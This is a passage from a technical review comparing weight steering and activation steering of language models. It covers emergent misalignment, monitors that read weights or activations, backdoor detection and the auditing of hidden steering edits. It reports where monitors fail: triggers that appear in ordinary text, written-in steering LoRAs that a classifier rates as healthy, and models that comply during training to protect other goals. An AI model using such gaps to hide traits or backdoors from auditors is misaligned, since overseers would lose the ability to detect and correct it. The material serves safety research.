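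The same paper includes the closest thing to a direct comparison of weights and activations. Nadaf removed the persona directions from the weight updates instead of ablating them in the activations, so the trained matrices couldn't learn to produce output along those directions. The model gave misaligned answers 26.6% of the time, compared with 26.7% without the restriction.

One likely reason is that a weight update can increase activations along a direction without writing along it directly. For example, if an early layer learns to write slightly more along a permitted direction, a later layer whose existing weights convert that direction into the persona direction will produce more of the persona direction. Ablating the activations also blocks this path, because it removes the persona direction whichever weights produced it.

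The comparison is imperfect because the activation experiment trained seven kinds of matrix and the weight experiment only two. The choice of weight directions also matters. When Nadaf instead blocked updates along directions taken from real misaligned fine-tunes, misalignment fell, but the share of answers judged misaligned dropped only from 22.6% to 20.9%.

Softer restrictions on activations can fail too. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalises the model during training when features linked to misalignment move away from their original values in the harmful direction. To choose the features, you first have to train a misaligned copy of the model. Nadaf cites a finding that, with this method, misalignment returned in the second pass through the data. Nadaf also says that Chen and colleagues' penalty on persona vectors failed because the model learned the trait along other directions.

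Any of these methods should beat stopping training earlier. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), early stopping completely avoided 71% of cases of emergent misalignment while keeping at least 90% of task performance. According to the paper, concept ablation offers a better trade-off but requires interpretability work on each new model.

Contrastive weight steering could also be used preventatively, by adding the bad trait's weight direction to the model before fine-tuning and subtracting it afterward. The added weights would replace the steering vector used in preventative steering. Fierro and Roger do not appear to have tested prevention by either route, and there seems to be no later direct comparison of contrastive weight steering and preventative steering.

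### What would count as a cure?

Emergent misalignment may be less stable than the first results suggested, which makes it harder to judge whether a fix works. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. Misalignment appeared as expected after the first stage, and about 40 safe examples seemed to remove it. The model then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

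But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. They also report in their abstract that the rapid recovery largely disappeared, but their results are stronger evidence against the immunity than against the recovery. Nadaf reads the results the same way. Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment, so the experiment doesn't show that it is unreal, but a cure that depends on the length of the answers is a weak one.

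Even the original control result doesn't always reproduce. In some of Nadaf's own fine-tunes, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version, the control, did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. At rates this low, a method can appear to work because there was little misalignment to remove, so a test of either steering route should start with a model that is clearly misaligned.

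Standard test questions can also miss misalignment that remains in a model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave at most 0.4% misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a system prompt told it to write its answers as Python strings, the rate was 25.0%. They also tried to repair models trained on insecure code by training them further on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless answers. The repaired models could pass the standard test and still be misaligned when the prompt contained coding cues.

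Inoculation prompting, a close relative of preventative steering, showed the same problem. The training prompt asks for the bad behaviour or gives an innocent reason for it, so training on the bad answers puts less pressure on the model to adopt a worse character. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiment, inoculation cut misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero. But Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts resembling the inoculation could bring the misalignment back, even when they had the opposite meaning.

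Dubiński and colleagues didn't test steering, but preventative steering could have the same weakness. A model trained with a vector always present might learn to misbehave only when its activations resemble those it had in training. Checking this would require testing the finished model on prompts that resemble the training data, and again with some of the vector added back.

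## Which route makes a change in the model easier to detect?

A deliberate weight edit is easier to find than an activation addition because only the edit leaves a difference between two checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights). For traits that a model picks up by accident in fine-tuning, the evidence is much stronger for monitors that read activations than for monitors that read weights. But nobody seems to have tested the best methods of each kind on the same fine-tunes.

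You can measure with a direction as well as add it, so the directions from the two recipes can help you check whether a model is learning a trait nobody asked for during training. They can also help an auditor check whether someone has steered a finished model.

### Projection and cosine

To monitor activations, rescale a trait's steering vector to length one and call it $d$. Run a fixed set of prompts through the model before fine-tuning and again at each checkpoint. Average the activations at one layer each time to get $\bar h$, and see how far the average has moved along $d$:

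$$\Delta s = \bar h_{\text{after}} \cdot d - \bar h_{\text{before}} \cdot d$$

If $d = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the average activation moves from (1, 2) to (3, 2), the projection onto $d$ rises from 2.2 to 3.4, a drift of 1.2. The measured drift depends on the prompts. If the model shows the trait only when users ask about money, and none of your prompts mentions money, the drift may be close to zero.

To monitor weights, subtract the original weights from the checkpoint to get the task vector $\tau$, then compare its direction with the trait's weight direction $w$:

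$$\cos(\tau, w) = \frac{\tau \cdot w}{\|\tau\|\,\|w\|}$$

Suppose a model has four weights, and the trait's direction in weight space is $w = (2, 1, 0, 2)$. One fine-tune changes the weights by (2, 0, 1, 2) and another by (1, 0, 2, −2). All three vectors have length 3, so the cosines between the two changes and $w$ are 8/9, or 0.89, and −2/9, or −0.22. The first fine-tune has moved the model towards the trait, and the second has moved it slightly away. Building $w$ takes two other fine-tunes, but after that you can make this comparison from the checkpoints alone, without running the model.

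Activation drift grows with the size of the change, but the cosine does not depend on it. If the first fine-tune had stopped halfway, at (1, 0, 0.5, 1), its cosine would still be 0.89, although the model would probably show less of the trait.

Cosines in real models are also far smaller than these. Two unrelated directions in a space of ten billion weights typically have a cosine of around 0.00001, and Nadaf measured a spread of about that size for a random direction in a 14-billion-parameter model. A cosine of 0.02 is therefore thousands of times larger than expected by chance, but harmless fine-tunes could reach 0.02 as well, so interpreting it requires a comparison with control fine-tunes.

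### Similarity to an "evil" weight direction

Fierro and Roger built "evil" weight directions in two ways, from fine-tunes on the datasets that cause emergent misalignment and from answers to personality questions. They then measured the cosine between these directions and the weight changes of other fine-tunes, some on misaligning data and some on control data. With a few exceptions, they could tell from the cosine which fine-tunes had used misaligning data, without having to find a prompt on which a model misbehaved.

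The personality questions are the harder test, because a direction built from bad advice might partly encode what advice looks like. It would then match other fine-tunes on advice whether or not they caused harm. Fierro and Roger present the result as preliminary.

One study used LoRA because it worked better for monitoring than full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt found a similar difference when they measured how much of a weight change lay along the misalignment direction found in a model's activations. For a LoRA trained on insecure code, the share along that direction was 3.7 times what chance would predict. Under full fine-tuning, the change was spread thinly over many directions, and its component along the misalignment direction had the opposite sign. But full fine-tuning on insecure code also produced far fewer misaligned answers in their experiments, so a weaker signal isn't necessarily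 a missed detection.

Fierro and Roger doubt that this kind of monitor is very useful yet. It produces one number for evilness, which may be unreliable, and a developer can't tell from a high value which behaviour has changed or what to do about it. They also expect it to miss some kinds of misalignment. People have to recognise a trait before they can make examples of it, so the direction may not match forms of misalignment that are too subtle to notice. And if a model reaches harmful conclusions through flexible reasoning while it runs, rather than because training worsened its character, its weights may contain little that the cosine could detect.

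However, they point out that a weight monitor could catch a trait before it affects an answer. An activation monitor might struggle to detect a model that behaves well on every test prompt but badly after deployment. They think many serious forms of misalignment would show up in the weights, for example if training made a model care slightly more about the wrong goals and comply during training to protect those goals. Their experiments can't test this, because the fine-tuned models they used misbehave openly.

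### Why a misalignment gradient makes a poor monitor

Nadaf compared fine-tunes with a different direction in weight space and got a much worse result. Each of 195 test items had a prompt $q$, a misaligned answer $a^+$ and an aligned answer $a^-$ of similar length. The margin is the model's preference for the misaligned one, in Xu and colleagues' sense:

$$M = \log p(a^+ \mid q) - \log p(a^- \mid q)$$

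The gradient of $M$ at the original weights, $\nabla M$, is the direction in which a tiny change to the weights raises the margin fastest. Nadaf measured the cosine between this gradient and the first training step on several datasets. Nadaf also measured the cosine between the gradient and the total weight change in three fine-tunes that had made the model misaligned.

| Weight change | Cosine with the misalignment gradient |
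|---|---|
| First step, insecure code | 0.0194 |
| First step, the same code presented as teaching material | 0.0179 |
| First step, secure code | 0.0184 |
| First step, harmless chat | 0.0235 |
| First step, insecure code no longer matched to its requests | 0.0317 |
| Whole fine-tune, bad medical advice | 0.0028 |
| Whole fine-tune, risky financial advice | 0.0037 |
| Whole fine-tune, extreme sports | 0.0033 |

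A monitor that alerted on high cosines would flag harmless chat before insecure code and rank the three misaligned models as the safest.

The gradient did contain a faint signal. On the same test prompts, the first step on insecure code scored 0.0014 higher on average than the first step on the educational version, and it scored higher in 69% of the groups of related prompts. But you can only see a difference that small by comparing the dataset with a harmless version that contains the same code, which a developer with one suspicious dataset doesn't have.

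This gradient is a close relative of contrastive weight steering. Suppose you fine-tune one copy of the model on the misaligned answer and another on the aligned one, and stop each after a single small step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$. Then

$$w = \theta^+ - \theta^- = \eta\,\nabla \log p(a^+ \mid q) - \eta\,\nabla \log p(a^- \mid q) = \eta\,\nabla M$$

So the gradient is what the weight recipe would produce if you stopped it almost immediately. In a real run, each step starts from weights that earlier steps have changed, so the overall change after hundreds of steps can point in quite a different direction from the first step. Nadaf's results suggest that it does, since the cosines for the finished fine-tunes are five to seven times smaller than the cosine for the first step on insecure code.

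The gradient at the start of fine-tuning and a contrastive direction built from other finished fine-tunes can disagree. In a made-up example with two weights, suppose the gradient is (1, 0) and the contrastive direction is (1, 4). A harmful fine-tune changes the weights by (1, 3), and a harmless one changes them by (3, 1).

| Fine-tune | Cosine with the gradient | Cosine with the contrastive direction |
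|---|---|---|
| Harmful, (1, 3) | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Harmless, (3, 1) | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The gradient ranks the two fine-tunes in the wrong order, while the contrastive direction ranks them correctly. Nadaf's result is therefore a warning that a contrast between good and bad answers isn't enough to make a good weight monitor, but it doesn't refute Fierro and Roger's result. Fierro and Roger compared finished fine-tunes with a direction that also came from finished fine-tunes. Nadaf compared finished harmful fine-tunes with the first training steps on harmless data, and didn't measure the gradient's cosine with any finished harmless fine-tune.

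In another, more encouraging measurement, Nadaf found that a fine-tune's weight change was concentrated about a hundredfold in a small set of directions taken from finished misaligned models. Nadaf didn't build a matching set from harmless fine-tunes, so some of that overlap may be common to any fine-tuning.

### Seven trait directions in the activations

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for either kind of monitor. They measured drift along seven directions instead of one: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. They built each direction from the original model using opposing system prompts, as in the activation recipe, but read the activations at the prompt's last token, before the model began to answer.

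They then fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with LoRA. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and recorded the seven drifts. For each model, they fitted a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict the rate of misaligned answers from those seven numbers. They trained the forests on data from fine-tunes on insecure code, bad medical advice, a mixture containing some harmful requests that had been answered, and ordinary maths.

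The test used 468 checkpoints from fine-tunes on three other datasets. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, which made 217 dangerous and 251 safe. The monitor missed four of the dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and wrongly flagged five of the safe ones (2.0%). Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random dangerous checkpoint above a random safe one, was 0.989, compared with 0.5 for guessing. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous.

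Nghiem and colleagues gave simpler monitors the same test:

| What the monitor reads | Dangerous checkpoints missed (%) | Safe checkpoints flagged (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift along seven trait directions | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.989 |
| Drift along one "evil" persona vector | 3.7 | 25.5 | 0.939 |
| Total size of the activation drift | 24.0 | 2.0 | 0.959 |
| Size of the LoRA change in each layer | 17.1 | 10.8 | 0.937 |
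| Total size of the LoRA change | 50.2 | 16.7 | 0.760 |
| Training loss | 47.0 | 15.9 | 0.763 |

The two LoRA rows come closest to comparing weight and activation monitoring directly, but they use only the size of the weight change, while Fierro and Roger's cosine uses only its direction. A row for that cosine would have tested the two routes properly. The table does show that the single persona vector, the obvious activation monitor, catches nearly every dangerous checkpoint but also flags a quarter of the safe ones.

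The choice of traits mattered a lot. Predictions based on seven directions for traits such as formality and humour missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and those based on seven random directions missed 43.9%. The prediction method mattered too. A simple linear method, given the same seven drifts as the random forest, missed 16.6% and wrongly flagged 21.1%. The headline figures come from the random forest, which did best of the three methods that Nghiem and colleagues tried.

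### Large drift in a harmless fine-tune

Any fine-tuning changes a model's activations, so a monitor could score well by detecting a large change in the model. Nghiem and colleagues checked this with a fourth test dataset, which contained dangerous advice about extreme sports. They had GPT-4o write a harmless answer to each question, then fine-tuned separate copies of each model on the dangerous and harmless versions.

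The harmless fine-tunes also drifted a long way, 72% as far as the dangerous version in Llama and 65% as far in Qwen, although they gave misaligned answers at most 0.46% of the time. The monitor still classified most checkpoints correctly, missing 6.2% of dangerous ones and flagging 0.9% of safe ones, because the seven drifts formed a different pattern in the harmless fine-tunes. Only the full set of seven numbers distinguished an earlier pair of Llama fine-tunes, which had moved equally far along the main direction of drift but gave misaligned answers 4.0% and 29.2% of the time.

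This is a good reason to be wary of any monitor that reduces a model to one number, whether it reads activations or weights.

The monitor gives little advance warning. Across 24 fine-tunes that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the 6% threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. You could use it to decide when to run a full behavioural test, but not to stop a run before the model becomes dangerous.

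The monitor also depends heavily on its calibration. Applied without changes to full fine-tuning, it still ranked checkpoints well but missed about 22% of the dangerous ones, because the drift built up within ten steps instead of about sixty. On a new 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint before recalibration and 16.4% of them afterward. When the model was already misaligned before fine-tuning, recalibration didn't make the monitor reliable. The calibration data also has to include fine-tunes that went wrong. In a separate analysis, leaving out three datasets of harmful advice raised the miss rate to 7.6%, and leaving out the extreme-sports data as well raised it to 68.0%.

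Nghiem and colleagues didn't test backdoors or models that behave differently when they detect a test, the two cases where Fierro and Roger hope weights will have the advantage.

### Looking at the weight difference without choosing a trait

Monitors that use a trait direction need someone to build that direction, which isn't always possible. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* reports that the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b refused to write any "evil" answers when the system prompt used that word, so the standard recipe had no positive examples. A vector from a fine-tuned variant of the model solved the problem. The weight recipe would have the same problem if it relied on the model's own answers.

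Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, avoid choosing a trait. They take the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base model for each matrix that writes to the residual stream, and split it by singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

Perin and colleagues split a weight matrix in the same way, but here the output directions $u_i$ are the useful part. Fine-tuning changed the layer's output most along the directions with the largest $\sigma_i$. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the top 20 from each of two matrices per layer, which gives 1,280 directions in a 32-layer model.

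The monitor then records the highest and lowest cosine between each direction and the fine-tuned model's activations during ordinary conversations. If one direction's cosines have stayed between −0.10 and 0.25 and a new prompt produces 0.60, the monitor flags the prompt and widens the range. With $n$ similar prompts in random order, the chance that the last one sets a new high or low along a given direction is at most $2/n$, so the chance of a false alarm across $t$ directions is at most about $2t/n$. With 1,280 directions, that limit falls to 1% after 256,000 prompts.

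The main test used backdoored models, which drop their safety training when a prompt contains a secret trigger. In eight of nine setups, the monitor caught at least 93% of the triggered answers, with false alarms below 1%. Zhong and Raghunathan's summary reports those figures for all nine, but their results include a LoRA model where the monitor caught only 66.7%. They think this happened because the model's trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations. If so, the monitor had already learned to treat the trigger as normal. Detection was much better in a rerun with other trigger words.

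Another monitor used for comparison measured only how far apart the two models' activations were. On five models with poisoned training feedback, the weight-based directions caught 98.7% to 100% of triggered prompts, while the activation comparison caught 11.5% to 97.4%. It was harder to flag questions about knowledge that a developer had tried to erase from the model, with catch rates from 36% to 95% for three erasure methods.

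This method takes directions from the weights and checks the activations to see when the model uses them, so it needs prompts that trigger the behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan also used it to look for unknown changes. They ran a million conversations through three instruction-tuned models and had a language model describe the conversations that scored highest and lowest on each direction. Emoji came up far more often for Qwen 2.5 7B than for the others, and in a follow-up test Qwen used emoji in half its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. An auditor could learn something new this way, but wouldn't find a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of the conversations.

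In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues use a "weight lens" that needs no such prompts. They told a model to love cats, for example, and had it continue random number sequences. They then trained a copy of the model on 100,000 of those replies, which contained only numbers, and the copy picked up the interest in cats. To find the trait, they projected the copy's LoRA change onto the model's vocabulary, which shows the words whose scores the change would raise. According to their summary, this identified the trait of nearly every copy without the training data.

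These experiments tested traits such as animals, colours and household objects, each of which has its own word. Sycophancy might be harder to find because a model can flatter users without mentioning flattery. Amjith and colleagues also found that copies trained by a model that expressed hatred of owls shifted their representations of images towards owls about as much as copies trained by one that expressed love for them. If the weight lens works the same way, it might show that a model had learned something about deception but not whether it had become more deceptive.

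### Auditing a deliberate steering edit

If you have the original checkpoint, you can always tell that somebody has edited the weights, because the subtraction won't give zero. Working out what the edit does is harder. The easiest case is when you already have the direction. Someone who adds $\alpha w$ with a positive $\alpha$ changes the weights by exactly that amount, and its cosine with $w$ is 1 at any strength. Even if they later fine-tune the model for something unrelated, the edit may remain visible. Suppose the later change is three times as long as the edit and at right angles to it. The cosine of the total change with $w$ is then

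$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2}} \approx 0.32$$

which is still enormous by the standards of real models. An auditor who has to build their own version of $w$, from other examples and other random seeds, will get a lower number.

A change in the weights can't be found by subtraction without the original checkpoint. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied their method to the fine-tuned weights alone, detection ranged from perfect in some models to nearly random in others.

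A monitor trained to recognize bad fine-tunes may also miss a steering edit. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, made 38 LoRAs for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Some came from ordinary training on good answers, and others from training the model to prefer the worse of two answers. For a third group, Paul computed steering vectors and wrote them directly into the LoRA matrices, without any training. A classifier that used only the weights separated the good and bad training runs perfectly, but it rated every steering LoRA as healthier than every badly trained one.

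Paul's explanation is that training spreads a change over many directions, while a written-in vector produces a change of almost rank one. The classifier had learned to recognize the pattern that training leaves. The test set had only a few LoRAs of each kind, and all the steering LoRAs made the model write garbled text, so they poorly represent edits that someone would use. Paul didn't test Perin and colleagues' converted edit or contrastive weight steering, but the result seems more relevant to the converted edit, which is also rank one, than to contrastive weight steering, which gets its direction from two training runs.

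An activation addition doesn't change the weights, so an auditor has to inspect the software that runs the model or record the activations as it runs. An auditor who can record the activations can easily detect the addition by running the same prompt with and without steering, because the activations at the steered layer differ by $\alpha v$ at every token where the software adds the vector. Conditional steering would be harder to detect because it doesn't affect most prompts. An auditor who can only exchange text with the service could compare its answers with those of the published model, but a hidden system prompt could cause the same differences.

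Another possible method is to fine-tune the model to report when it is being steered. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes doing this with seven models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The best one detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts not used in training, with no false alarms on unsteered controls. Whether the models detected new types of vector depended on how similar these were to the training vectors. The training also made the models easier to steer on a test of factual questions, and it raised their compliance with harmful requests by 22 percentage points even without steering.

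Without such training, a model's answer may be poor evidence that it detected a change. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports injecting an emergent-misalignment vector into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and asking whether it noticed anything. The probability of "yes" rose by 2.0 percentage points on average, but it rose by 16.6 points on unrelated control questions, so the vector mostly made the model more inclined to say yes.

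## What does each route cost, and does its effect last?

Weight steering takes more work to set up, but the edited model runs as fast as the original. Activation steering takes little work to set up but adds a little computation for every token the model generates. Which is more efficient overall depends on how heavily people use the model and whether they all want the same trait at the same strength. A weight edit stays in place through further training, but its effect on behaviour may not last.

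### The price of adding a vector at every token

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) calculates that adding one vector to the activations of Llama 2 7B increases the computation per token by about 0.00003%. A 100-token steering instruction in the prompt adds 0.41% for each generated token, over ten thousand times as much. The model also has to process the instruction before it generates anything.

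Measured slowdowns are much larger, probably because the software has to step into the computation to add the vector. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *EasySteer*, built steering into vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. They timed a 1.5-billion-parameter model with vectors made of zeros, which leave the answers unchanged, so any difference in speed came from the steering itself. These are the losses in tokens per second:

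| What the software adds | One request at a time: up to 128 / 2,048 tokens | Many requests together: up to 128 / 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One vector at one layer | 10.6% / 13.6% | 10.3% / 4.2% |
| One vector at all 28 layers | 21.3% / 16.2% | 12.3% / 6.5% |
| Three vectors at all 28 layers | 34.4% / 23.0% | 18.9% / 9.4% |

Xu, Mei and colleagues call the overhead modest throughout, which is fair for long answers in large batches but not for a single short request with three vectors. They also report speeds 10.8 and 22.3 times those of two older steering libraries. But those libraries run on slower general-purpose software, and without their unsteered speeds we can't tell how much of the gap is due to steering.

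Other measurements vary widely. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025), which proposes a rival method that intervenes only once, reports that activation steering takes about 15 milliseconds per token, compared with 10 without it, and that the gap is wider in larger batches. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* found a slowdown in Llama 3.3 70B too small to distinguish from measurement noise, but it tested only one request at a time.

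Model size may explain part of this. EasySteer's single vector added about 1.7 milliseconds per token on short single requests. The 70-billion-parameter model already takes 61 milliseconds per token, so the same delay would slow it by less than 3%.

With enough use, a weight edit takes less total GPU time than steering, and you can estimate roughly when. By Panickssery and colleagues' figures for Llama 2 7B, two fine-tunes take about 40 GPU-minutes and a steering vector takes under five. If steering slows the model by 4.2%, the weight edit makes up for its extra 35 minutes of training after about 14 hours of continuous use on one GPU. If the slowdown is 0.3%, the lowest figure in this section, that takes about eight days. A busy service would reach either point quickly, but a researcher trying out twenty traits on a few hundred prompts would reach neither.

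Choosing the strength takes about as much work for weight edits as for activation additions, because most of the work is generating and judging test answers at each setting.

### Switching the effect off, or setting it for each user

In activation steering, the strength is a number that the software reads as it runs. EasySteer takes the vector and its settings through a request interface, and can limit the vector to particular tokens or positions. Setting the strength to zero restores the original model, because steering doesn't change its weights.

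An edited checkpoint gives every user the same trait at the same strength, so serving two strengths at once takes two checkpoints. You can remove the edit by subtracting $\alpha w$, but keeping a copy of the original is safer because rounding may prevent the subtraction from restoring every weight exactly.

There is a compromise if the two fine-tunes used LoRA. You can leave the original weights alone and store the difference as a separate LoRA, usually called an adapter, by putting the matrices side by side:

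$$B^+A^+ - B^-A^- = \begin{pmatrix} B^+ & -B^- \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} A^+ \\ A^- \end{pmatrix}$$

The server then computes the original output and adds the adapter's contribution, multiplied by the strength. This makes weight steering adjustable for each request, but it again requires extra computation for every token.

The added time grows with the number of different adapters in use. In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran batches of 256 requests on Llama-3.2-3B. The median time to generate one token for every request rose from 21.9 milliseconds with 8 adapters in the batch to 48.8 with 128. For each adapter, the standard software sets aside enough GPU work for the whole batch, even if only ten requests use that adapter. Sizing the work to the adapter with the most requests instead cut the time spent on adapters by 28%. Two strengths of one trait might also count as two adapters,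 because the usual formula sets strength per adapter, not per request.

Turning a trait on or off in the middle of a conversation can be slow if it's done with an adapter. A model saves some results of its attention calculations for each token in the KV (key-value) cache so that it doesn't have to repeat them. Switching on an adapter late in a long conversation normally forces the model to process all the earlier text again with the new weights. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) describes the long wait this causes before the first new token and presents a type of adapter that can reuse the old cache.

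Switching an adapter off has the opposite problem, because some of its effect can remain. Li, Wang and colleagues use this to save time. Their system applies the adapter while the model processes the prompt and generates the first few tokens, then drops it but keeps the cache. On medical questions, dropping the adapter after one generated token skipped 92% of its work and lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by only 0.63 points. The losses were larger on school maths and science questions, and accuracy fell much further when they also switched the adapter off during the prompt.

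The adapters tested were trained for tasks rather than traits, so we don't know how long a flattering tone would last after its adapter was switched off. Steering vectors should also leave traces in the cache, since later layers compute their cache entries from steered activations. You would have to recompute the cache to remove the traces of either method, and the model would still see the text it had written while steered.

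### Storing many traits

Steering vectors are far smaller than weight edits. The table gives approximate sizes for Llama-3.1-8B, assuming two bytes per number and rank-32 LoRAs on all linear layers.

| Stored form | One trait | 100 traits |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector for one layer | 8 kB | 0.8 MB |
| Contrastive weight edit, kept as an adapter | 336 MB | 34 GB |
| Whole edited checkpoint | 16 GB | 1.6 TB |

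Disk space is cheap, but adapters have to be in the GPU's memory when the model uses them. That leaves less room for the KV cache, so the server handles fewer requests at once. In *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026), making each Mistral 7B adapter sixteen times smaller raised throughput by 6.0% with 128 adapters in GPU memory and by up to 17.9% with 512. When the server had to keep copying adapters in from ordinary memory, the gain was 9.5% with 128 and 25% with 512.

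*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) divides the work of steering into three parts: training a method once, setting it up for each new concept, and running it on each token. Ordinary vectors add almost no computation per token, but someone has to make a direction for each concept from fresh examples. The paper's proposed method, FLAS, avoids this setup by computing the steering as the model runs, so each token takes longer.

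You can also put several edits into one checkpoint, as Kasliwal and colleagues did with categories of refusal. That removes the storage problem, but users can no longer turn the traits up or down separately.

### Steer2Edit: finding which parts to strengthen

A developer may want a method that takes little work to set up, like a steering vector, and adds no computation when the model runs, like a weight edit. Perin and colleagues' converted edit is one attempt at this. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is more selective and uses the vector to determine which parts of the model to change and by how much.

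They treat each attention head, and each single neuron in an MLP, as a separate component with its own output weights $W_i$. Every component gets an edit of rank one:

$$\Delta W_i = \lambda_i\,\hat v_i\,\hat k_i^\top$$

Here $\hat v_i$ is the steering vector for that part of the layer, rescaled to length one, so the edit changes the output only along the trait's direction. The vector $\hat k_i$ determines which inputs set off the change. Sun and colleagues want the edit to act most on the inputs for which the component already writes most along $\hat v_i$, and they show that this requires $\hat k_i$ to point along $W_i^\top \hat v_i$. Substituting that in gives

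$$\Delta W_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\|W_i^\top \hat v_i\|}\,\hat v_i \hat v_i^\top W_i$$

which is easier to interpret. The product $\hat v_i^\top W_i h$ is the amount of the trait that the component already adds for input $h$. The edit scales that amount up or down, and does nothing if the amount is zero.

To set $\lambda_i$, they measure the cosine $g_i$ between the steering vector and the component's output for an average input. Components with a small cosine get no edit, and the rest get

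$$\lambda_i = \text{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{|g_i| - \rho\alpha}{\rho(1-\alpha)}$$

where $\rho$ controls the total amount of editing and $\alpha$, which isn't the steering strength here, controls how many components to leave alone. With $\rho = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the cut-off is 0.2. A component with a cosine of 0.5 gets $\lambda = 1.5$, one with 0.1 gets nothing, and one with −0.3 gets −0.5, which weakens its push against the trait. None of this needs gradients or fine-tuning.

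Sun and colleagues report that, at matched performance on other tasks, safety improved by an average of 17.2% and truthfulness by 9.8% over the strongest steering baseline, and reasoning was 12.2% shorter. Safety means refusing harmful requests disguised by two kinds of jailbreak. Utility in the table is average accuracy on maths, programming and common-sense questions.

| Model | Unedited: attacks refused / utility (%) | Activation steering: attacks refused / utility (%) | Steer2Edit: attacks refused / utility (%) |
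|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 66.6 / 51.8 | 79.4 / 37.9 | 97.0 / 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.9 / 76.6 | 85.4 / 76.0 | 98.2 / 76.0 |

The advantage over steering is large in both models, but only Qwen kept its other abilities. Llama's utility fell by 16 points, which is a large loss for most uses.

Some of Steer2Edit's improvement may come from picking the right components rather than from editing weights. With Steer2Edit, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 88.2% of attacks and had a utility of 28.0%. With AUSteer, an activation method that also selects individual units, it refused 77.2% and had a utility of 30.2%, so neither method was better on both measures. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of editing weights, because the components were selected separately for each method. They also compared Steer2Edit with ordinary fine-tuning, but not with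 contrastive weight steering.

### WAQS: folding in a push that depends on the input

Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, begin with a different kind of probe. A linear probe scores an activation $x$ for a trait, and the score rises fastest in the same direction wherever you start. Their quadratic probe allows that direction to change:

$$f(x) = x^\top W_p\,x + w_p^\top x + b_p$$

The matrix $W_p$, which is symmetric, and the vector $w_p$ come from training the probe on examples with and without the trait. The direction in which the score rises fastest is $2W_p x + w_p$. Adding $\alpha$ times that direction to the activation gives

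$$x' = (I + 2\alpha W_p)\,x + \alpha w_p$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This is a matrix multiplication plus a constant, which is what a layer's own linear step does. So if $x = Wh + b$, you can replace $W$ with $(I + 2\alpha W_p)W$ and $b$ with $(I + 2\alpha W_p)b + \alpha w_p$, and the layer produces steered activations with no additional step. Zhu and Khalili prove that a smooth probe more complicated than a quadratic can't be folded in this way.

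A one-dimensional example shows why the dependence on $x$ might help. Suppose the score is $f(x) = 2x - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2$, which is highest at $x = 2$. Its slope is $2 - x$, so steering with $\alpha = 0.5$ moves 0 to 1, leaves 2 where it is, and moves 4 back to 3. A fixed vector would add the same amount to all three, including 4, which is already past the maximum.

On TruthfulQA, a judge model rated 41.6% of Llama-2-7B's answers true with the quadratic method, compared with 39.5% with a mean-difference vector and 38.1% with a linear probe. When Zhu and Khalili replaced the changing direction with its average over the training examples, the share fell to 38.6%, which suggests that the small gain came from adapting to the input. The jailbreak results are less clear than Zhu and Khalili claim. They report that their method had the lowest attack success on all three attacks, but on one of them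 a rival method scored 0 and theirs scored 9.

In their speed test, Llama-3.1-8B generated 2,636.7 tokens per second both with and without the folded edit, and 2,629.1 with a fixed vector added as it ran. Folding was therefore about 0.3% faster than adding the fixed vector, but it means you can't change the strength for each request. The speed advantage would be larger over a method that has to recompute a complicated direction for every token.

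Folding the steering step into the weights is exact only at some points in the model. CAA and persona vectors usually act on the residual stream, which carries values forward through a path that has no weights, so there is no matrix to fold $I + 2\alpha W_p$ into. The constant $\alpha w_p$ also needs a bias, which the Llama models lack, so the result isn't always the standard checkpoint that Zhu and Khalili describe.

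### Does a built-in effect survive more training?

Other people often fine-tune a model after its developer releases it. Glass and colleagues tested how this affects steering that the developer has built into the weights, using five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

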